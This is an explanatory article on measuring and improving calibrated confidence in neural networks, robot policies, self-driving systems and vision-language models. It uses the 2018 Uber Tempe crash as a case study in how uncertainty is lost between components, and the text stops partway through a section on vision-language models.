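# Calibrated Confidence and Uncertainty Estimation in Learned Robots and Vision-Language Models

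## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

Calibrated confidence is a number that a system attaches to its output and that matches how often such outputs are correct. If a classifier labels a hundred medical scans with a confidence of 0.8 each, it is calibrated when about eighty of the labels are correct. The idea comes from forecasting (Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950). Machine-learning researchers took it up because other decisions depend on the number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. When the network cannot confidently tell whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking.

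A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "Which glass is clean?", it generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities are the obvious candidate for a measure of its confidence.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands for a robot. Developers usually build one by further training an existing VLM on recorded robot motion. Some VLAs, including OpenVLA and RT-2, output each command as a sequence of tokens, so every command comes with token probabilities. Others, such as π0, use flow matching, which generates an action by moving random noise step by step along a learned velocity field. This produces smooth motion but no token probabilities.

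A policy is the learned rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one kind of policy. It runs in a closed loop: after the robot acts and the scene changes, the policy chooses again from new camera images.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first image to success, failure or a time limit. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) uses the example of a household robot asked to pick up a wine glass. If the policy outputs a calibrated confidence of 0.95 before the robot moves, the owner may reasonably let it go ahead. At 0.55, it is better to clarify the instruction or hand the job to a person before the gripper touches the glass.

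### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Write C for the confidence that a policy reports on a trial and Y for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

Calibration therefore means that 80% of the trials with a reported confidence of 0.8 succeed, and likewise at every other value. For a classifier, Y is 1 when the top label is correct, and C is the probability the network assigns to that label. The probability in the formula is taken over the whole population of trials, so calibration depends on the tasks and surroundings as well as the policy. For example, a policy that is calibrated in one kitchen may not be calibrated in a darker one.

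Calibration is separate from accuracy. A robot that succeeds once in ten attempts and always reports a confidence of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but close to useless, and Zollo and Zemel warn that a well-calibrated policy may still fail often. Conversely, a classifier that is right 99% of the time but always reports 0.7 is accurate but badly underconfident.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures. A monitor that stops the robot on the lowest-scoring 10% of its attempts needs only discrimination, because it uses only the order of the scores. Calibration becomes necessary when someone uses the score as a probability to decide whether a risk is acceptable, for instance when an owner won't let the robot handle crystal with less than a 90% chance of success.

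### The formulas

Nobody can check the definition directly, because C varies continuously and any finite set of trials contains few or no repeats of a given value. The usual way round this is to group trials with similar confidence into M bins B₁ … B_M and compare averages. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where N is the number of trials, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) their success rate and conf(Bₘ) their mean confidence. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, success rate against confidence, and a calibrated system lies on the diagonal. The diagram hides how many trials each bin holds, so a dramatic gap may rest on a handful of cases.

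*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two opposing biases in estimates of ECE. Binning lowers the estimate because overconfident and underconfident trials in the same bin cancel. Small samples raise it because the success rate in a bin with few trials differs from its true value by chance. In one of the paper's comparisons, changing the number of bins reversed the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration error. The small-sample bias is serious for robots. With 500 trials in 12 equal bins, the set-up that Zollo and Zemel use for each group of tasks, each bin holds about 42 trials, and a perfectly calibrated policy with success chances near one half would still show an ECE of roughly 0.06 from sampling noise alone.

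The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses logarithms instead:

NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ)].

Lower is better for both the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL), but NLL penalizes confident failures more heavily. If a trial fails at confidence 0.99, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the NLL penalty is 4.6. At confidence 0.9999, the Brier penalty is almost unchanged, but the NLL penalty doubles to 9.2, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

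Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the report with the best expected score is the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true chance of success is p and the system reports c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part vanishes when c equals p, and no choice of c affects the second. Averaged over all trials, with η(c) for the actual success rate among trials that receive confidence c, this becomes a split that Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, trace to work by Murphy in 1973:

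BS = E[(C − η(C))²] + E[η(C)(1 − η(C))].

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how informative the score is. The second term is small when the confidence values sort trials into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and largest when half the trials in every group succeed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful trial has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as one half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged but may ruin calibration.

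### Ten trials

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts at a task. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on five of them and 0.6 on the other five, and it succeeds three times in each group. Both groups therefore have a success rate of 0.6, which matches the reported confidence in the second group but falls 0.3 below it in the first. The first group makes up half the attempts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

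For the Brier score, the group at 0.9 contributes three penalties of 0.01 and two of 0.81, which total 1.65. The group at 0.6 contributes three of 0.16 and two of 0.36, which total 1.20. The sum of 2.85 over ten trials gives a Brier score of 0.285. Miscalibration accounts for 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 of this score, and the other 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, the penalty for not separating successes from failures at all. AUROC also shows no separation. Of the 24 pairs of one success and one failure, the success has the higher confidence in six, the failure has the higher confidence in six, and twelve are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

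If the robot instead reports 0.6 on every trial, ECE is 0, because six of the ten attempts succeed, and the Brier score falls to 0.24. Both measures improve, yet the constant report doesn't help the user distinguish the trials that will succeed from those that will fail. A score of 0.9 on the six successes and 0.8 on the four failures would rank every success above every failure, but its values would be far too high on average.

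| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five trials, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.829 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the successes, 0.8 on the failures | 0.38 | 0.262 | 0.707 | 1 |

The last row has the worst ECE in the table, but its score is the only useful one, because a simple correction could map 0.9 to nearly 1 and 0.8 to nearly 0. No such correction can make the constant useful. ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a robot's confidence is useful. A fairer test is whether the score beats the constant on the Brier score, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plot such a constant as their baseline for this reason.

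### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A robot may report a confidence of 0.5 because of aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the situation itself, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the robot is told to fetch the bowl when two bowls are on the table. It is epistemic if the instruction is clear but the robot has never handled a bowl of that shape. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail is as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but they can look the word up in a dictionary, while the result of the toss cannot be known in advance.

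The source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can decline to answer, wait or gather more information. Training on more bowls would help the second robot but not the first, which needs to ask a question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source may not matter when a system must answer immediately.

That example does not fit neatly into the textbook distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which is reducible, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is not. The uncertainty from the ambiguous instruction is irreducible only as long as the robot cannot ask for clarification. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue similarly that uncertainty from an underspecified request to a chatbot counts as aleatoric until the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which makes it reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had noted that two classes that overlap in one sensor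 measurement can separate cleanly when the learner adds a second.

The epistemic side of the distinction is also problematic, because *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty due to missing knowledge remains however much ordinary training data is added. In its construction, the answer depends on a hidden fact with two equally likely values, and data from the setting where the system works contain no information about that fact. The uncertainty stays at one bit until a single observation of another kind removes it. Similarly, a million more photographs of the outside of a closed carton would not show whether it is full, but a robot could find out by lifting it once. What counts as reducible therefore depends on what the robot can do. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers have used these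 two terms for more concepts than they can cover. The distinction is still useful for asking what a robot should do next, but it is less reliable as a method for computing two separate numbers.

### Ensembles and dropout

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) explains that a single network's output probability is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty because training produces only one fitted function. That function returns a value even for inputs far from the training data. The softmax, the last step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities summing to 1, can convert this arbitrary extrapolated value into a probability near 1. Many other functions would have fitted the training data equally well but given different values for the same input, and a single network's output does not reflect that disagreement.

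Gal and Ghahramani propose estimating a network's uncertainty with dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same input through the network many times, and take the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. They tested this on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, using networks to extrapolate well beyond the training period. The ordinary network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. The network with dropout left on also predicted a senseless value, but the spread was wide enough for a user to see that the prediction was unreliable.

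Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty by combining the predictions of several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train the networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Training each network on its own resampled portion of the data made the results worse, and random starting weights and data ordering were enough to make the networks differ. In the paper's tests, the ensembles matched or beat dropout and expressed higher uncertainty on inputs from unfamiliar datasets. With the default setting, the method requires training five networks and running all five for every prediction.

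Ensembles also suggest a way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If all five members predict 0.5, they agree that the outcome is uncertain, which points to aleatoric uncertainty. If some predict nearly 0 and others nearly 1, the average may still be about 0.5, but the disagreement suggests epistemic uncertainty. In the standard formula, total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. In practice, the two parts are hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so either could replace the other with about the same results. They also note that theorists disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is when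 members are split between 0 and 1. Those who define it as disagreement consider it maximal, while those who define it by the number of models that remain plausible consider it near its minimum, since only two remain.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Recalibration takes a trained network as it is and fits a small correction to its confidence on held-out examples. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, is the classic form. For a yes-or-no prediction with raw score z, the corrected confidence is

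q = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The numbers a and b are the pair that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out set. When a is positive, the correction preserves the order of the scores, so it can improve calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged.

Temperature scaling is the version for many classes. It divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax:

q = max softmax(z / T).

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The top-ranked class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues found that fitting this single number cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The fitting took a fraction of a second. A more flexible method that fitted a matrix of parameters raised the same network's ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the held-out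 set. That result is a reason to use a correction with few parameters when only a few hundred robot trials are available for calibration.

All of this assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The robot planner KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help, and that method's guaranteed error rate depends on a similar assumption.

### Are modern networks badly calibrated?

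The 2017 study by Guo and colleagues is best known for finding that newer, deeper networks were much too confident. The small networks of the 1990s and 2000s were less accurate, but their probabilities were fairly trustworthy. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a 110-layer one. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation all went with worse calibration, though the study did not claim to have shown causes. It did suggest a plausible mechanism, which is that a large network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 1. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test data got worse, so the network's accuracy improved at the expense of its probabilities.

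Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued, although many readers had expected it to. Some of the most accurate recent designs, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were also among the best calibrated, and their calibration decayed more slowly on corrupted or unusual images. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining explained the difference, which suggested that architecture was responsible. Minderer and colleagues also compared models from the same family in a setting where a system may abstain for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model incurred a lower total penalty than the better calibrated one at abstention rates of up to 70%.

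Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models are underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was underconfident with an ECE of 0.094 while classifying 86.2% of test images correctly. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. Under severe image corruption, however, scaling made calibration worse. At the highest severity, another model, EVA, had an ECE 0.034 higher with scaling than without it. The likely reason is that scaling had raised the model's confidence to suit clean images, and its accuracy then dropped on the corrupted ones.

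Language models show a similar pattern, with calibration depending on the stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that models are well calibrated after pretraining and become less so when they are trained to be assistants. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed across several models that late training or fine-tuning adds little accuracy and substantially raises calibration error. VLAs are VLMs that have been trained further, so there is some reason to expect the same of them, though these experiments covered image classification and multiple-choice questions, not robots. Nine years of results have given no rule for predicting whether a given model is calibrated, so calibration has to be measured on the tasks and in the conditions where the model will work.

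### Why robots are harder than classifiers

Calibration is easy to measure for an image classifier because the network gives one answer per image, and each image has a label to compare it with immediately. A robot policy may choose hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether the attempt succeeded. The individual actions aren't labeled right or wrong, and the only label comes at the end of the attempt, too late for a warning to be useful.

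The steps also depend on one another. A slightly crooked grasp at two seconds may make the pour fail at ten, and each action changes the next camera images. Confidence in the next movement can therefore differ from confidence in the task, even for a policy that imitates its demonstrations perfectly. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a gripper that opens and closes at random while the arm travels empty, because the people who recorded the demonstrations fidgeted with it. A policy trained on those recordings will rightly be highly uncertain about the gripper command, but that command does not affect whether the task succeeds. They therefore fit confidence to the outcomes of whole rollouts and compute the Brier score at successive moments within them.

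Measuring a robot's calibration requires rollouts with known outcomes, which take time and labour to collect. Guo and colleagues had 25,000 labelled images for validation on one dataset and another 25,000 for testing. A robot must carry out the task to produce each label, and someone must then reset the scene. Zollo and Zemel ran their calibration study entirely in simulation and estimate that an equivalent study on physical hardware would take thousands of robot executions. Simulators avoid the manual resets, but they omit sensor noise, delays and worn hardware, which are among the conditions most likely to make a calibration fitted elsewhere inaccurate.

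## The 2018 Tempe crash and the proposal to carry uncertainty through a self-driving system

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline of the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it passed a single label, with no indication of uncertainty, to the component that predicted her path.

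The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road and take over in an emergency, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The agency listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### How the car handled the pedestrian

The car was a modified Volvo XC90 travelling at about 44 mph. Its software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It used the label to predict the object's path. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and refined this prediction using the vehicle's earlier positions. It predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions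 and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
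| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. A few successive positions would have shown her sideways movement, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough. Uber had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously under the label "pedestrian". Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

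At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and avoiding a collision would have required braking beyond the limits Uber had set. This triggered "action suppression", a one-second period in which the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

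Before the delay began, the car was already too close to stop within Uber's limits on automatic braking. Uber capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so braking had to start roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. When the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the car could still have stopped within those limits if the software had predicted the right path.

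### Passing on a distribution instead of a best guess

The year before the crash, McAllister, Gal and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that errors spread in this way from one component of a self-driving system to the next. They cite an earlier fatal crash in which a car's perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky and passed the mistake on to motion planning. They propose that each component output a probability distribution instead of a single answer, and that the next component take that distribution as input.

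The paper's example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. Perception detects the car but misses that its indicator is flashing and that it is in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its best guess, the later stages get no sign that the car may turn. If it passes on a distribution, the best guess is still wrong, but the distribution gives some probability to a flashing indicator, so the planner can allow for a turn.

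**Perception** estimates what objects are around the car, where they are, and where the car is. Under the proposal, it outputs a probability for each object's existence and class, along with a distribution over its position. Bayes' rule combines evidence from different sensors. For the neural networks at this stage, McAllister and colleagues suggest Bayesian deep learning, which treats a network's weights as uncertain. Dropout is one way to approximate this.

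**Prediction** estimates where everything will be over the next few seconds. For a single object, the chance of a collision is a sum over the things it might be:

P(collision) = Σₖ P(class k) · P(collision | class k).

McAllister and colleagues suggest representing a whole scene as a map in which each cell holds the probability that something will occupy it. The map weights each object's contribution by the probability that the object exists and spreads that contribution out according to the uncertainty in the object's position. In 2017 they knew of no work on scene prediction that took uncertain inputs.

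**Planning** is the first stage at which the system has to commit to a decision. It chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. It can also choose an action because it will reduce uncertainty, such as moving to get a better view.

Computing all this in time is difficult. One way to pass on a distribution is as a set of samples, each a complete version of the scene. If perception supplies 50 versions and prediction draws 50 futures from each, the planner has 2,500 futures to consider every time it updates its plan. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is of limited use in real-time systems, and they leave finding a more efficient representation as an open problem. The number of futures also grows with the number of road users. Ten vehicles with five possible manoeuvres each have nearly ten million joint futures. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based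 Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) reduce these to five by combining the first manoeuvre of every vehicle, then the second, and so on, but this leaves out almost all the combinations.

### When to brake

Suppose that needless braking costs 1, a collision costs 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If the probability of a collision is p, driving on has an expected cost of 1,000p and braking has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car should brake when

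1,000p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

Now suppose the true probability is 5% but the system estimates 0.05%. The planner calculates an expected cost of 0.5 for driving on and about 1 for braking, so it drives on. The true expected cost of driving on is 50. Over a thousand such situations, a calibrated system would brake every time, needlessly in 950 cases, at a total cost of 950. The miscalibrated system would have 50 collisions, at a total cost of 50,000. The opposite error adds much less cost. If the true probability is 0.05% and the system estimates 5%, it brakes at a cost of about 1 when driving on would have had an expected cost of 0.5.

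The dangerous mistake has little effect on ECE. The gap between 5% and 0.05% is less than 0.05, so if such situations make up 1% of the test set, they add only about 0.0005 to the total. Verifying probabilities near the threshold also takes a lot of data. After 3,000 comparable situations without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still about 0.001.

A different problem arises when perception passes only its best guess to the planner. Suppose perception gives a dark shape a 70% probability of being a shadow and a 30% probability of being a pedestrian, and a pedestrian there would have a 20% chance of stepping in front of the car. The collision probability is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, 60 times the threshold. But perception outputs only "shadow", so the planner calculates a risk of zero, even if the original probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Lowering the planner's threshold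 doesn't help, because zero is below any positive threshold.

Such a low threshold risks many false alarms. When the collision probability is only just above 0.001, about 999 of every 1,000 stops are needless, even with perfect calibration. Hard braking can also lead to rear-end collisions. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in self-driving mode in the 18 months before Tempe, 25 involved another vehicle hitting the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking. McAllister and colleagues accept that a trade-off is necessary, since a car that only minimised collisions would never move.

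The calculation can take account of this. If needless emergency braking carries a penalty of 20 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 0.02. A gentler response can have a much lower threshold: if easing off the accelerator carries a penalty of 0.05 and prevents half of collisions, it is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.0001. A car that slows slightly at an early, small risk may never have to decide whether to brake hard. These numbers are illustrative, and someone still has to choose the real ones.

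### What this might have changed in Tempe

The NTSB's timeline gives labels and predicted paths but no probabilities, so it does not show how confident the classifier was. If the probabilities were spread across several classes, passing them on could have let the prediction stage track one object of uncertain type and keep its earlier positions, which the system discarded when the label changed. If the classifier jumped from 99% "vehicle" to 99% "other" and back, passing on those probabilities would have reproduced the same jumps. The software would also have needed calibration, because labels that contradict each other several times in a second cannot all be 99% reliable.

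Neither change would have been enough if the system gave crossing the road a probability of zero. Multiplying that zero by the probability that she was a pedestrian still gives zero, and under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a zero prior. McAllister and colleagues list detecting such wrongly specified models as an open research problem.

More ordinary fixes would probably have prevented the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to account for jaywalking, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before, which prevented the collision. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25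 mph. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off when the car drove itself. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The crash is therefore a good example of information lost between components, but weaker evidence that calibration was needed to prevent it.

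### Tests of uncertainty-aware driving

Shah and colleagues, who include McAllister, tested the idea in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. They ran one planner on predictions from two models with nearly identical designs. Trajectron++ uses the past movements of other road users, and HAICU also uses the probabilities of their classes. The planner keeps the car out of a region around each other vehicle. The region is large enough to contain that vehicle's future position with a chosen probability, so it is larger when the prediction is less certain.

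With predictions reaching eight seconds ahead, the planner had an overall driving score of 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. A baseline that assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction scored 0.72. The standard errors were about 0.04, so HAICU's lead over this baseline may be due to chance.

A larger problem with reading the result as support for passing on class uncertainty is that the driving benchmark, nuPlan, supplies no class probabilities. HAICU had learned from such probabilities in training but did not have them during the driving test. Both models had an ECE of 0.13, and HAICU's advantage was in negative log-likelihood (1.95 against 3.29), which also rewards sharper predictions. The experiment shows that the quality of the predicted distribution affects driving, but it does not isolate the benefit of passing class probabilities from perception to prediction.

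Shah and colleagues also measured the effect of too much caution by multiplying HAICU's predicted variances by a constant. The driving score was 0.73 with the original variances, 0.77 when they were a third as large, and 0.64 when they were five times as large. HAICU was underconfident, so the planner left more room than it needed. Reducing the variances to a quarter let the car make more progress but shortened the average time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds.

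Information about uncertainty can also let a car drive less cautiously. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, trained simulated drivers to cover 150 metres quickly behind vehicles that braked periodically. The researchers sometimes deleted vehicles from the driver's view. A driver trained with a reliable view always crashed when a vehicle in front of it was missing from view. A second, trained with deletions but given no signal of when they occurred, became cautious all the time. A third received a signal identifying which vehicles were missing. It braked less than the second in every test condition, and in a sample run it dropped back when the view ahead was unreliable and closed up again when the view was reliable.

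The third driver still finished only 33.33% of its trials under mixed conditions. Its uncertainty signal was also designed to be perfect, whereas a real perception system would have to estimate its own errors. Grabowsky and colleagues therefore provide evidence that a driver can learn to use an accurate uncertainty signal, but not that current estimates are accurate enough to use.

### Driving models without separate stages

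Many recent driving models learn perception, prediction and planning together in one network, so the proposal may seem obsolete. These end-to-end models can perform very well. *SafeDrive* (2026) reports 61 collisions in 12,146 NAVSIM benchmark test cases, or about 0.5%.

McAllister and colleagues had recommended training the components together, because training a perception system alone may give outlining clouds as much weight as identifying the car ahead. They wanted the network to keep interpretable intermediate outputs, such as depth and object classes, and to carry uncertainty between them. Some newer models also pass uncertainty from perception to planning. *UncAD* (2025) estimates the uncertainty in the road map that its network builds from camera images, then uses that estimate in prediction, planning and the final choice of path. *SUPER-AD* (2025) uses uncertainty in perception to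 guide the planner, so the planner need not automatically rule out uncertain areas.

Another approach is to measure the uncertainty of the finished plan. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) found that mutual information, a measure of disagreement between a network's sampled predictions, was a promising predictor of crashes in a simulator and could be computed in real time. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) generate 128 possible paths from one frame of sensor data. A simple safety rule based on those paths raised the driving score by 1.7%. *UnsDrive* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 75% in the collision rate, but that came from three changes combined, and only one of them was a method for choosing paths with uncertainty in mind. End-to-end systems can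 therefore use uncertainty, but the benefit is either modest or hard to separate from that of other improvements.

### Calibration in unfamiliar conditions

McAllister and colleagues wanted epistemic uncertainty to measure familiarity, so that a car would become more cautious in situations unlike its training data. Two years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested how reliable such estimates remain under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared methods including dropout, ensembles and temperature scaling on images, text and advertising data. For photographs, the researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five levels of intensity.

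Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse with every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on ordinary images, but its ECE rose markedly on heavily distorted ones. On shifted advertising data, it produced a worse Brier score than no correction. Networks trained on handwritten digits still gave highly confident answers with most methods when shown images from a dataset that contained no digits.

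This is a serious problem for the braking rule, because a system is most likely to report 0.05% instead of 5% in conditions missing from its calibration data, such as unusual glare or fog. (Poor visibility is also at issue in a federal investigation of Tesla.) Ensembles held up best in the comparison, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but Ovadia and colleagues note that the best methods tended to need the most computing. They tested classifiers rather than cars, and their tests predate current driving models.

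Current models still have trouble with unfamiliar situations. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested two end-to-end planners in simulated scenes designed to be dangerous. The planners collided in 28.0% and 37.5% of the scenes. Retraining on scenes that targeted each planner's weaknesses reduced the rates to 12.2% and 19.2%. These figures measure collisions, not calibration, but they bear on a question that McAllister and colleagues left open, which is whether to improve the uncertainty estimate or the model itself. Here, improving the model prevented about half the collisions without relying on an uncertainty estimate. Preventing the rest would require further improvements to the model or a reliable warning when the planner can't handle a situation.

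## Vision-language models that state their confidence in words

A planner that weighs risks needs a probability from the model that interprets the scene. A VLM returns text, but its users can get a probability by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree, or asking the model to state a percentage.

### Where the number comes from

Token probabilities cost nothing extra, since the model computes them anyway. A common score is their average over the T tokens of the answer:

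c = (1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image, question).

Average token probability measures how likely the wording was, which is not quite the probability that the answer is true. If a model divides its probability between "cup" and "mug" for the same object, either word gets a low score although both are right. A model can also put nearly all its probability on one wrong word. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had an average token probability of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about photographs but answered only 55.6% of them correctly.

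Sampling agreement estimates confidence by having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and measuring how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. Ten samples need about ten times as much generation, and the method also has to determine which differently worded answers mean the same thing. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) note in *VL-Calibration* that when a second model does this, the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) point out in *IntroConformal* that sampling also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

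Stated (or verbalized) confidence adds only a few tokens to the answer. A typical prompt asks the model to reason step by step, then give its answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Not every model follows these instructions. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tried three prompts on SmolVLM, a small open model, and the best one produced a readable number for only one of five trial questions.

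Anyone can read token probabilities from a model with downloadable weights, but a closed model's are available only if the provider returns them. Ferdous cites a 2025 study of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus that used stated confidence because its researchers had no access to token probabilities. Sampling and stated confidence need only text output, so they work with any closed model.

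### Stated confidence and token probability on the same answers

Ferdous compared the two scores on two open models with about two billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. The models had to name the dish in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test on 18 degraded versions of the photographs, with blur, glare, heavy compression, tilt, reduced resolution or low light.

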